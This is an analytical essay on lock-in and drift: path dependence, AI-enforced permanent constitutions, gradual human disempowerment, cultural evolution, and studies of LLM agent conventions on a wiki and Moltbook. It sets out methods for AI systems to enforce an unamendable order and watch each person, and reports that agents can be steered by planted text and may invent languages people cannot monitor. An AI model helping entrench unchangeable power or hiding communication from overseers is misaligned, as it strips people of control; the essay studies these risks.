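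The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), comparing history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. He adds that disruption would decline well before discoveries run out, because fewer possible innovations remain as people explore more of them. If researchers found 5 per cent of the remaining major inventions each year, half would be left after about 14 years and 1 per cent after about 90. MacAskill expects AI to compress much of this process into years or decades.

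#### A coalition that new technology cannot threaten

Technology could stop threatening a ruling group even earlier. According to Finnveden and colleagues, a new technology affects which group's values prevail only if the competing groups are roughly equal in power to begin with. A coalition that already dominated the world and had as many loyal AI systems as it wanted would keep power even if a small group of rebels invented a better rifle, because it could copy the rifle and make far more of them.

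This argument is stronger than the argument from maturity because it doesn't need discovery to end. But it is about whether challengers could win, and a black ball would let them cause destruction even if they had no hope of ruling. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a dominant institution could, with few resources, watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building such weapons. It could even halt technological progress altogether, though doing so too early might prevent it from leaving Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. In either case, discovery would stop being dangerous to the rulers because they controlled it, even if there was more left to discover.

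#### Mathematics, design and social invention

The claim that invention runs out is most plausible for engines, weapons and spaceships, because physics sets firm limits on speed and efficiency. Mathematics has no comparable end, because no finished theory could settle every question. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements about whole numbers unprovable.

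Most new theorems would not change who holds power, but some could. Public-key cryptography relies on a few problems that people believe are hard, and Green points out that too few people have studied them for anyone to be certain they are. A government that sends signed orders to its machines would be in serious trouble if somebody learned to forge the signatures. It could reduce this danger by sharing secret keys with each machine in advance, because some methods of authentication with shared keys are secure against any mathematical discovery. So even if there are always new theorems to find, they may not keep causing upheaval.

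The number of possible designs is finite in principle but far too large to exhaust. With 300 components that a designer can include or leave out, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of them would be useless or would differ only slightly from something that already exists. Believers in technological maturity can therefore say they mean only the major inventions, but nobody can be sure which untried combinations are minor. Still, a civilization that had found nothing important for a million years would have good reason to be confident that the rest were minor.

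The idea of an endpoint is hardest to apply to social invention. Finnveden and colleagues include new methods of social organization among the technologies that can change values, so a mature civilization would need to have found all the major ones. But whether a voting system, a currency or a religion works depends on people's existing beliefs and the institutions around it. Each one that succeeds changes those beliefs and institutions, and can make something workable that would have failed before. Unemployment insurance, for instance, would have made little sense before large numbers of people worked for wages.

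A list of social inventions could therefore go out of date whenever society changed. It might stay complete if society had also stopped changing, but then maturity could not explain the stability. Military superiority is also not much help against a social invention, because the people who adopt it may belong to the ruling coalition.

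## Institutions: how old rules persist and what AI enforcement would change

Institutions often outlast the reasons for them. During the Second World War, the American government limited wage rises but not most employee benefits, so companies that were short of workers competed for them by offering health insurance. The limits ended soon after the war, but most Americans under 65 still get their health insurance through an employer, although neither the government nor the companies were trying to design a lasting health system.

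Economists use "institutions" to mean the rules people live by, including constitutions, laws and customs. In everyday speech the word also covers the organizations that apply those rules, such as courts and ministries. People created many institutions on purpose, but an institution becomes an undirected force once it shapes events in ways nobody chooses any longer.

### Why old rules are hard to change

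People build on the rules they already have, which makes those rules hard to replace. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies with the Gauge Act, which set a standard width for most new track. The United States had more than twenty incompatible widths before its Civil War. According to Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Union's victory did much to make the British width standard there too. Companies could not recover the money they had spent on track, and a new line was more useful if trains from the old ones could run on it.

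The railways are an example of increasing returns, which means that the more people have adopted something, the more the next person gains by adopting it. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* traces much of the theory to papers that the economist W. Brian Arthur wrote from the early 1980s onward.

Path dependence is the lasting influence of early events that could easily have gone otherwise. Mathematicians illustrate it with an urn (unrelated to Bostrom's) that holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and the expected long-run share of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The hundredth draw changes the share by less than one percentage point. The share eventually settles, but it could settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and nothing about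 the colours explains where.

Politics may be especially prone to path dependence. Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* that small political events can have large consequences and that some courses of action become almost impossible to reverse. He gives four reasons. Political change usually takes collective action, so a citizen who dislikes the voting system can't switch to a better one alone. Institutions are densely connected, so changing one upsets others. People in power can use their authority to gain more of it, for example by redrawing electoral districts. Politics is also complicated and opaque, so voters often can't tell which rule caused a problem, whereas a company can see that it is losing money.

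Courts also keep old rules in place by following precedent. In 1922 the US Supreme Court ruled that professional baseball was not interstate commerce, which exempted it from federal antitrust law. Fifty years later the Court accepted that baseball was interstate commerce and called the exemption an anomaly, but kept it, partly because the clubs had built their business around it and Congress had left it alone.

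Rules also create people who will defend them. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson’s Path Dependence)* (2008) quotes the economist Douglass North's example that if a society's rules reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. Those pirates have skills and ships that would lose value under better rules. Selection might eventually remove bad rules, but North thought most economies in history had failed to produce rules that sustain growth.

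### How long institutions last

The American constitution has been in effect since 1789, which is extremely unusual. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that half of the national constitutions adopted since 1789 fail by the age of about 19, and only about a fifth reach 50.

These figures are close to what a constant risk of failure would produce. If half of all constitutions failed every 19 years regardless of age, 16 per cent would reach 50, and about one in 6,000 would reach the American constitution's present age of 237. The data cover fewer than a thousand constitutions, so luck alone probably doesn't explain why the American one has lasted. Elkins and his colleagues found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are easier to amend, more detailed, and drafted by more groups. The American constitution is short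 and very hard to amend, but judges have repeatedly changed what it means in practice.

A country can also replace its constitution and keep most of its institutions. France has had more than a dozen constitutions since 1791, yet most of the departments that revolutionaries created in 1790 still exist. French courts still apply a much-amended version of Napoleon's civil code of 1804.

Some economists have looked for even longer-lasting effects. From 1573 to 1812, Spanish officials in Peru and Bolivia forced villages in one region to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Melissa Dell (2010) compared places just inside the region's boundary with places just outside it. Nearly two centuries after the system ended, household consumption was about 25 per cent lower inside the boundary, and more children had stunted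 growth.

There are dozens of similar studies, and the economist Morgan Kelly has shown that many of them are much weaker than they look. Neighbouring places resemble one another, so two unrelated features that both come in patches will often line up on a map by chance. Suppose a study covers 200 districts that fall into ten clusters of twenty, and the districts in each cluster are all alike. The study then has ten independent observations rather than 200, and its true margin of error is √20, or about 4.5, times as large as the usual formula gives.

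In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Kelly tested 27 studies from leading journals by replacing the historical cause with random patchy patterns. In most of the studies, the random patterns often explained the modern outcome better than the historical cause did.

That result shows that many of these correlations are poor evidence that history has lasting effects, though such effects may still exist. Comparing places on either side of a boundary helps, because they tend to share a climate and a landscape, but each comparison still covers a single historical case. The historical record suggests that formal documents usually fail within a lifetime but that some arrangements survive for centuries. It contains nothing close to the stability that some researchers expect powerful AI to make possible.

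### How AI could keep an institution unchanged

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution run by powerful AI could pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim that this is technically feasible, not that anyone will do it. Their argument requires that the institution be able to store the goal, carry it out, keep it from drifting, and stop anyone from disrupting the institution itself.

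#### Storing the goal

Founders have always had to pass on their aims in writing, which leaves gaps. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by a new technology. But an AI system could discuss difficult cases with the founders at length, and engineers could then save a copy of the whole system for later generations to consult. If mind uploading becomes possible, the founders could save copies of their own minds.

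Stored data can decay, and the simplest remedy is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of an error in a given year. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them fail:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, at least three have to fail, and the probability falls to about 0.001 per cent.

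Five copies that somebody checks and repairs once a year would still fail about ten times in a million years. With eleven copies, the chance of even one failure in that time is about 0.04 per cent. Computers can protect long calculations in a similar way, by doing each step several times. The number of repetitions needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of a trillion steps needs about twice as many as a calculation of a million.

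All these figures assume that errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy on it, so the institution would have to spread its copies around the world. If there were even a 0.001 per cent chance each year that one event would corrupt every copy, the institution should expect this to happen about ten times in a million years, however many copies it kept.

#### Carrying it out without drift

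Storing an institution's goal perfectly does not help if nobody acts on it. Human officials also want money, status and an easier life. Developers might be able to build AI systems whose only goal is the institution's, but they do not yet know how to do this reliably. Finnveden and his colleagues expect the problem to be easier for a dominant institution than for a company racing its competitors. The institution would not need AI much more capable than people, and it could take as long as it liked to test each system in simulated crises and study its internal workings.

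Drift is harder to rule out. An AI system has to keep learning to act competently, and if its values are mixed up with the rest of what it knows, as human values seem to be, learning may change them. To guard against this, the institution could restart the original version of the system for each important decision. It could brief several copies differently and have them debate the answer. It could also assign supervisors who knew less about the details, and so had less exposure to whatever might have changed the system.

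The calculation about copies is little reassurance here. Random faults may affect one copy and not another, but a persuasive bad argument could change a hundred identical AI systems in the same way, and they would then vote for it unanimously. Different briefings and less-informed supervisors are meant to make the errors more independent. The trade-off is that a system that has learned nothing new may misjudge a new situation, while one that has learned enough to judge it may have changed.

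A sufficiently cautious institution could avoid the trade-off by preventing new situations from arising. It could forbid any philosophical inquiry that might unsettle its values, or stop technological and social change altogether. Finnveden and his colleagues consider this possible but certainly don't recommend it.

#### Preventing disruption

As the previous section explained, a dominant institution would have little to fear from inventive rebels. Natural disasters would not threaten it much either, because its copies and spare equipment would be all over the world. By one estimate, natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending civilization. Most of that risk comes from events that could block sunlight and kill crops, and machines with nuclear power could survive those events.

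The institution could even assign a loyal AI system to watch each person, though Finnveden and his colleagues doubt that much surveillance would be needed. They worry most about cyberattacks, since a very centralized world might have weaknesses that a more divided one would not. They also make an exception for alien civilizations, which could be stronger from the start.

### MacAskill's recipe for a permanent constitution

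Forethought's essay on path dependence applies these ideas to a constitution. MacAskill asks the reader to imagine a country, company or alliance that has become the world's dominant military power and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It could take four steps:

- Train an AI system to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
- Give this system the power to enforce it, either by letting it run the country or by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the system.
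- Store copies of the system in many places.
- Regularly reload the original system to check that the AI systems doing the work still have their original goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. Two rival countries could also enforce a treaty in this way if each could verify that the other's military AI systems would obey it. Such a treaty might prevent a war between them.

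Elkins and his colleagues found that flexible constitutions last longer, presumably because people who can amend a constitution have less reason to overthrow it. An AI-enforced constitution could last without being flexible, because people who wanted to change it could not overthrow it. It would have an amendment procedure only if its founders chose to include one.

### Why the usual causes of collapse might stop applying

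Every empire that its rulers expected to last forever has ended or changed beyond recognition. Finnveden and his colleagues argue that this is weaker evidence against permanent institutions than it seems, because past institutions failed for particular reasons that powerful AI could remove.

Foreign armies ended many regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire had existed for about a century when the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime by setting a better example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet officials lost faith in their system partly because people in the West were visibly richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign rivals to conquer it or to make its officials doubt the system.

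Other regimes changed when their leaders died. Caplan thinks succession problems were by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. AI systems do not age, and medicine might stop human ageing too. It is unclear how much this matters, because Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer.

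Rulers also depend on people who may turn against them. A coup needs soldiers who will join it or at least stand aside, so a coup would be impossible if loyal machines replaced the soldiers. New technologies have also upset old orders, but they would stop doing so at technological maturity, or earlier if one group was already dominant.

The argument therefore depends heavily on someone achieving dominance first. If several powers remain, they still face the pressure from rivals that Dafoe describes, and none of them could easily stop technological change for the sake of stability.

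Finnveden and his colleagues consider the arguments about storing goals and preventing disruption solid. They are less certain that AI systems would carry out the goals faithfully and without drift, because they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident that an institution could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by accepting complete stagnation. Leaving aside alien civilizations, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that this deserves a probability of at least 20 per cent.

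### Institutions that no longer need people

An almost opposite worry is that institutions will keep running but gradually stop serving anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which made this concern well known, argues that people could permanently lose control of their economies, states and cultures even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

People influence institutions partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' reliance on people to function may matter more, though it is easily overlooked, because it has forced institutions to treat people reasonably well. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. To make money, a company therefore needs people to work for it and buy from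 it.

States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that wanted a productive economy and a willing army had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who have families among the public and can refuse an order to shoot. Once AI systems generate the state's revenue and staff its army, a government could ignore its citizens and lose much less by doing so.

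Harmful ideologies also had limits, because a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. That limit would not apply to an ideology that AI systems could keep spreading.

#### Evidence from oil states

The closest thing to a test is the "rentier state", a country whose government gets most of its income from oil or other natural resources. Such a government doesn't need to tax its citizens much, so it has less reason to listen to them, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and wealthy families. Several Persian Gulf monarchies fit this description.

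Political scientists disagree about how general the pattern is. Michael Ross (2001) found that among 113 countries, those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over long periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil. Norway was a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it remains one. This suggests a state that already answers to its citizens may continue to do so after it stops needing their taxes. But Norway still needed Norwegians to run its hospitals, courts and army, so its example tests only part of the argument.

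#### Two degrees of disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people may be very comfortable. If the economy grew a hundredfold and people kept 1 per cent of its income, they would have as much in total as people have today, but they would have little say in how the other 99 per cent was used.

In the absolute version, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI companies might outbid them for land and energy, and suppliers might abandon them for more profitable customers. Medicines and entertainment could be nearly free while most people couldn't afford food and housing.

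Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy institution to correct an unhealthy one shifts the burden to the healthy one. If the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, for example, people who used to support the state through their taxes would depend on it for their living. The state would gain power over them just as it stopped needing them. Influence can also pass from one institution to another in harmful ways, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their money to sway governments and public opinion.

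### Arguments about who would keep power

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the humans who own capital. If they do earn wages, governments can tax those wages, or competition among AI systems that can easily copy themselves may push them down to almost nothing. Davidson accepts that most people might lose out, since many own very little, but a small group of humans would then be extremely powerful, which is different from all humans losing power.

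Ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, compares future owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land and had the political connections, but most of the new wealth went to others. Duvenaud also mentions kings, who once had great power and now perform ceremonies. He admits he has no decisive argument against the possibility that people could collect a small share of the income forever.

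The example of kings shows that formal authority can become empty, but English kings lost their power after open conflict. Parliament's supporters fought Charles I and beheaded him in 1649, and his son James II fled the country in 1688. Later monarchs gave up power with those precedents in mind. This history fits a struggle between organized rivals at least as well as it fits gradual disempowerment.

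Davidson's harder question is how the few dozen people who lead the main AI companies and the most powerful governments could lose control. If their AI systems are honest, the systems will warn them before it happens, and such a small group should be able to agree on a response. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend.

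His argument is strongest if the AI systems answer to those leaders personally. A government might instead build them to serve the presidency, the army or the tax office as organizations, partly because citizens would resist giving a president a personal army of machines. Officials at the top could then end up approving decisions they were unable to question.

#### Whether it is bad to hand over decisions

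People can hand decisions to AI without losing control. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to let well-aligned AI systems take over work that people do badly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) sets out how people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, finds nothing inherently wrong with deferring to them. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice, for example, gets more of what they want. Deferring is a problem if the user ends up with false beliefs or acts against their own values.

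But a patient can change doctors, and people might lose the equivalent ability. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo argues that every time an institution bypasses human judgement to save money, the people in it get less practice at judging, until they can no longer contest a decision even though they still have votes and official titles. This is plausible for skills that people need to practise, but Sahoo describes the mechanism without measuring how fast it works. AI advisers might also help people challenge decisions they could never have understood alone.

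*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds the condition that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Davidson expects the problem to develop slowly enough for people to see it and respond, with help from AI. But if Sahoo is right, their ability to respond would be shrinking during the same period.

#### Whether votes are enough

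*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes companies through which AI systems could own property, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

Pensioners are some evidence for this. They mostly don't work, yet many democracies spend more on them than on almost any other group because they vote in large numbers. But they live among relatives who do work, and the state depends on those relatives. There has never been a country that needed none of its voters, so we don't know how much influence votes would give people there.

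Another proposal is to give everyone a personal AI system to represent their interests. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that millions of separate representatives may fail to act together, while a company or a state can act as a unit. For example, each citizen's AI might correctly advise that one person resisting a new surveillance law would achieve nothing. The essay concludes that people would still need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens.

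#### Whether people would resist

Jedlička's paper contains the most thorough objection from 2026. The paper argues that such scenarios include many feedback loops that make things worse, but hardly any in which people notice the harm and organize against it. They also assume that AI spreads similarly everywhere, although the European Union, China and the United States already regulate it differently. Jedlička expects conflict, reversals and different outcomes in different places.

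His historical examples support part of this. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI.

But the Luddites lost after the government sent in thousands of soldiers, and the writers won because the studios still needed their scripts. Both cases fit the claim that people have leverage when others need their work. Jedlička is probably right that people would resist, and the examples suggest that resistance would work best before AI can replace the strikers and the soldiers.

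*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues instead that *Gradual Disempowerment* is too optimistic about today's institutions, because its proposals rely on institutions that can recognize and correct their own mistakes. If today's institutions can't do this, they have less far to decline, and plans that depend on good government may fail from the start.

### Whether anyone holds the institution to a purpose

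The two predictions involve much the same technology. To see how they differ, suppose a government puts AI systems in charge of its pension agency. In one version, the founders state that the agency exists to keep old people out of poverty. A stored AI system that understands this aim regularly compares the agency's results with it and has the authority to correct the staff. This arrangement is a small example of what Finnveden and MacAskill describe, and it could last for a very long time.

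In the other version, ministers tell the agency's AI systems to process claims quickly and cut costs. The systems do this by making the forms harder to complete, so fewer people apply and spending falls. Officials give every instruction and every AI system obeys, but nobody is responsible for asking whether old people are better off.

The extra checking in the first version takes resources and causes delays. Competition discourages it, because a state or company that lets its machines pursue simple targets may grow faster than one that keeps stopping to compare the results with its purpose. An institution's founders could accept these burdens more easily if they had no serious rivals. They would also have to settle on a purpose first, which a dictator could do more quickly than a democracy.

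Stability and disempowerment could also happen one after the other. If engineers build a permanent enforcement system after the agency has spent thirty years cutting costs, they may mistake its current targets for its purpose. The stored copies and error correction would then accurately preserve a goal that no one had ever chosen for the long run.

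## Culture and ideologies: how ideas spread among people and AI systems

People can follow a practice for centuries without knowing its purpose, and sometimes their health depends on the practice. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon eat bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, separate the fibre and starch from the liquid, and boil the liquid to make a drink. They leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them.

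In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich points out that one person would find it hard to discover the value of the steps Amazonian people use to process cassava. Boiling the root removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness. A cook who only boiled it would save days of work and feel fine, because the remaining cyanide takes years to damage the body. Portuguese traders took cassava to Africa without the Amazonian methods. Many African communities developed good methods of their own, but badly processed cassava still poisons people there.

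### How customs evolve

Cultural evolution, which is selection acting on what people learn from one another, can explain such customs. Households prepare cassava in slightly different ways, and children copy their elders' methods, including steps that look pointless. Families whose methods remove more of the poison are healthier, so more of their children survive and more neighbours imitate them. After enough generations, nearly everyone uses a safe method without knowing about cyanide. Nobody recorded how the Tukanoan method arose, and early cooks may have understood more than this account assumes.

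People don't copy at random. In the 1980s the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson worked out mathematically what happens when people prefer to copy some models over others. One such bias is conformity. Suppose 60 per cent of a village uses one method and the rest use another. If each child copies one randomly chosen adult, the share stays at 60 per cent on average. If each child instead looks at three adults and follows the majority, a share p becomes

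3p² − 2p³

in the next generation. The 60 per cent becomes 65 per cent, then 72, and after six generations 99.8. This happens even if the majority's method is the worse one.

People also copy those who are successful or admired, often without knowing which habits led to their success. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay written after an interview with the economist Robin Hanson, gives a half-serious example. Countries that wanted Britain's industrial power in the nineteenth century copied whatever the British did, which is why people across the world now wear suits and play golf.

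### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson thinks this process has broken down. In *Our Big Oops* he compares culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver's corrections keep up with the bends. Similarly, culture needs enough variety and strong enough selection to keep up with changes in the environment and with its own random changes. Otherwise it becomes maladaptive, meaning it no longer helps the people who have it survive and multiply.

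Three hundred years ago, by his account, conditions were good. The world's population doubled about every thousand years, so the environment changed slowly. There were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine or disease soon destroyed any that went badly wrong. Now the world economy doubles in less than twenty years. National cultures have absorbed the peasant ones, and a single elite culture is absorbing the national ones. Cultures rarely die, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.

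Hanson thinks cultural evolution still works for business practices, because a company can try a new one alone and competition sorts good practices from bad. He worries instead about norms that a person can't easily change alone, such as how many children to have or how long to spend in education. The main selection still acting on these norms is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect.

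He expects the world's population to peak and fall, innovation to stop with that fall, and insular religious groups such as the Amish to then take over. There are about 400,000 Amish, and if they kept doubling every twenty years, they would number 8 billion in about 286 years. That would require fourteen doublings in a row, with hardly any of their children leaving or choosing to have smaller families.

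*Considerations on Cultural Drift* accepts that modern culture is badly maladapted but doubts Hanson's forecast of collapse. Hanson relies partly on a model by the economist Charles Jones in which a shrinking population produces fewer ideas, but Jones wrote that his results were not a forecast. The essay also quotes Boyd, who thinks universities and laboratories have made progress depend less on population than it did when ideas spread informally between villages. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

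The essay's better argument is that machines could replace the missing researchers. Hanson agrees, but doubts that AI will become capable and cheap enough in the 50 to 100 years he thinks remain. That doubt is hard to sustain given how much research AI agents already do at OpenAI.

But machines that keep innovation going would not necessarily fix the norms. Hanson thinks AI would add to cultural selection only if AI systems were free to evolve their own cultures, separate from human ones. That selection would favour whatever helped those cultures spread, which might be of no use to people.

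A norm can be maladaptive without being bad. For example, a society with few children may be very good to live in. Hanson replies that people who want to achieve anything through their descendants need to have some. This is a good reason to worry about norms that lead to extinction, but not to prefer whichever norms spread fastest.

### Ideologies with and without foresight

Hanson's activists act on purpose, but the result can still be called drift because people can push hard for a set of ideas without anyone choosing where those ideas lead. *The Choice Transition* makes this point about ideologies in general. An ideology encodes preferences about what the world should be like, but it can't anticipate anything. Historically, the people acting for ideologies haven't been farsighted enough to make up for this.

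Religion may be an example. In the interview *Joe Henrich*, Henrich says the gods of small societies are often whimsical, and people can bribe or trick them. He and his colleagues argue that as societies grew, cultural selection favoured powerful gods who cared how people treated strangers, because believers could cooperate in larger groups. If so, these beliefs changed history without any believer intending it. Researchers dispute whether moralizing gods came before or after large societies. Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues reported in 2019 that large societies usually came first, but retracted the paper in 2021 after critics objected that it had treated missing records as evidence that such gods were absent.

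The medieval Catholic Church came closer to steering cultural change. *The Third Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on AI, markets and states, notes that a pope could excommunicate a king, which dissolved the oaths of loyalty that held his kingdom together. The Church also trained its own officials and chose who would lead them. It still lost much of its power over several centuries, through the Reformation and the rise of stronger states. It had loyal servants and could punish opponents, but it didn't have enough foresight to stop these forces while they were small.

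Better forecasting could change this. According to *The Choice Transition*, farsighted supporters could put an ideology firmly in control by ensuring that only those who would reliably follow its principles ever made crucial decisions. The supporters would provide the foresight that the ideology lacks.

### Conventions among language models

AI systems might supply that foresight, but they may also develop habits that no one chose. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested for such habits with a simple naming game.

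Each population had 24 copies of one language model. At each step the program picked two of them at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each copy could see its last five interactions but wasn't told that it belonged to a group. The researchers ran the game with three versions of Meta's Llama and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

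Every population settled on a single letter. Three of the four models did so by about round 15, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

Groups settled on some letters much more often than others. To find out why, the researchers limited the choice to Q and M. With no history, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in 10,000 trials, which is consistent with having no preference. By the third interaction, it chose M about 56 per cent of the time, and the group then tended to settle on M.

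The bias arose because agents responded unevenly to experience. An agent that had failed twice, playing M against Q and then Q against M, next played M 85 per cent of the time. An agent with the same history but with M and Q swapped played Q only 45 per cent of the time. Each agent was therefore biased after some histories, though not when its memory was empty, so a safety test that starts every conversation afresh would miss the bias.

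The researchers then added agents that always used the rejected letter. The share of the population needed to overturn a settled convention ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any of these added agents.

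Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognized a well-known game from their training data and reproduced its known result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, accept that models recognize a coordination game. But when asked, every model they tested described a game against one opponent. If agents had kept the first letter that worked, as the models recommended, different pairs would have stuck with different letters and the group would never have agreed. Training data can explain why the agents tried to match each other, but not why a small minority could reverse the outcome.

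### Agents on a public wiki

A convention about one letter is a minimal form of culture. Richer evidence comes from June 2026, when thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing began using a small public wiki to help one another with a timed test. Nobody had asked them to cooperate. Each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards, so one group could pass things on to the next only through the wiki's pages.

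*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) used the wiki's complete record to compare what agents wrote with what they could have seen beforehand. It studied 1,201 usernames, which correspond roughly to agents. The usernames contained 4,128 pieces, such as "Scout" or "Helper", only 256 of them distinct. If two in ten recent names contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it too. Agents chose pages in a similar way. If a page made up a fifth of the list of recent edits, a newcomer had about a one-in-five chance of choosing it, and the page's past popularity made little difference.

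For wording, the three researchers separated copying from the model's own habits. Suppose two forms compete, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of the test. If a share s of the examples on the page use the first form, the chance that the next agent uses it is

a + (1 − a − b)s

Here a is the chance that an agent writes the first form after seeing only the second, and b is the chance that it writes the second after seeing only the first. An agent therefore follows habit with probability a + b and copies the page the rest of the time. Habit accounted for about 9 per cent of choices between terms agents coined on the wiki, 23 per cent of choices between near-synonyms, and 28 per cent of choices about things like capital letters.

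These figures can be used to estimate how long an outsider's influence would last. If each group of agents saw only what the previous group wrote, habit would halve the effect of a planted form after about two groups at 28 per cent, and after about seven at 9 per cent. Real pages keep old text, so the effect could last longer. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that someone could steer such a population just by writing first, without access to the models. New terms and procedures would be the easiest to plant, because the agents have no competing habits.

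The record shows only what was available to read, not what each agent read. It is still strong evidence of very fast cultural transmission, with a cultural generation on the wiki lasting about an hour.

### Moltbook and the human share of machine culture

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, seemed at first to show far more. Its agents founded a religion about crustaceans and published manifestos against humanity. But *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that people were probably behind most of this. Agents on the site normally run on a regular schedule, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting them. Of 9,838 accounts with enough posts to judge, 15 per cent looked autonomous, 55 per cent looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of six famous episodes clearly began with an autonomous agent. Timing is an imperfect clue, but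 the site's security was so poor that people could also post directly as any agent.

The agents also seemed to learn little from one another. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that agents did not start writing more like their own most popular posts, or more like posts they had commented on, beyond what chance would produce.

Communities on the site nevertheless grew apart. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed 42 of them within a set of about 179,000 agents over 100 days, and a standard measure of the difference between the communities' vocabularies rose by a third. The communities diverged because of which agents joined and stayed, not because long-standing members became more alike. Newcomers already resembled the community they joined, and agents that fitted in stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks on average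 compared with 3.4. The agents' hidden instructions may explain much of this sorting, since a person who tells an agent to care about cryptocurrency makes it more likely to join a cryptocurrency community.

The results probably differ from those on the wiki because Moltbook agents have standing instructions that define a personality, while a wiki agent arrived with no name and had to pick one from what it saw. The studies also measured different things, and an agent could borrow a word from its neighbours without changing what it usually writes about.

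Nearly all the material the agents used in both places came from people, because language models learn from human writing. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found so much templated and duplicated text that it raises the possibility that the agents were producing a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online. On the wiki, "Scout" and "Helper" were ordinary English words. The agents selected some forms over others and added a few terms of their own. Their tendency to copy may also come from human text.

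The cassava method required many improvements, each building on earlier ones. There is much less evidence that agents can accumulate improvements in this way than that they copy. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave groups of three agents a shared text store that gradually decayed, and no other memory between turns. The agents cooperated, worked out ways to manage the store, and kept developing texts for longer than the decay alone would have allowed. *GlossoGen* (2026), a study of languages that groups of agents invent, concludes that current models have the ingredients for culture that accumulates over generations. It also finds that agents can develop languages that people can't monitor, even without pressure to hide what they write.

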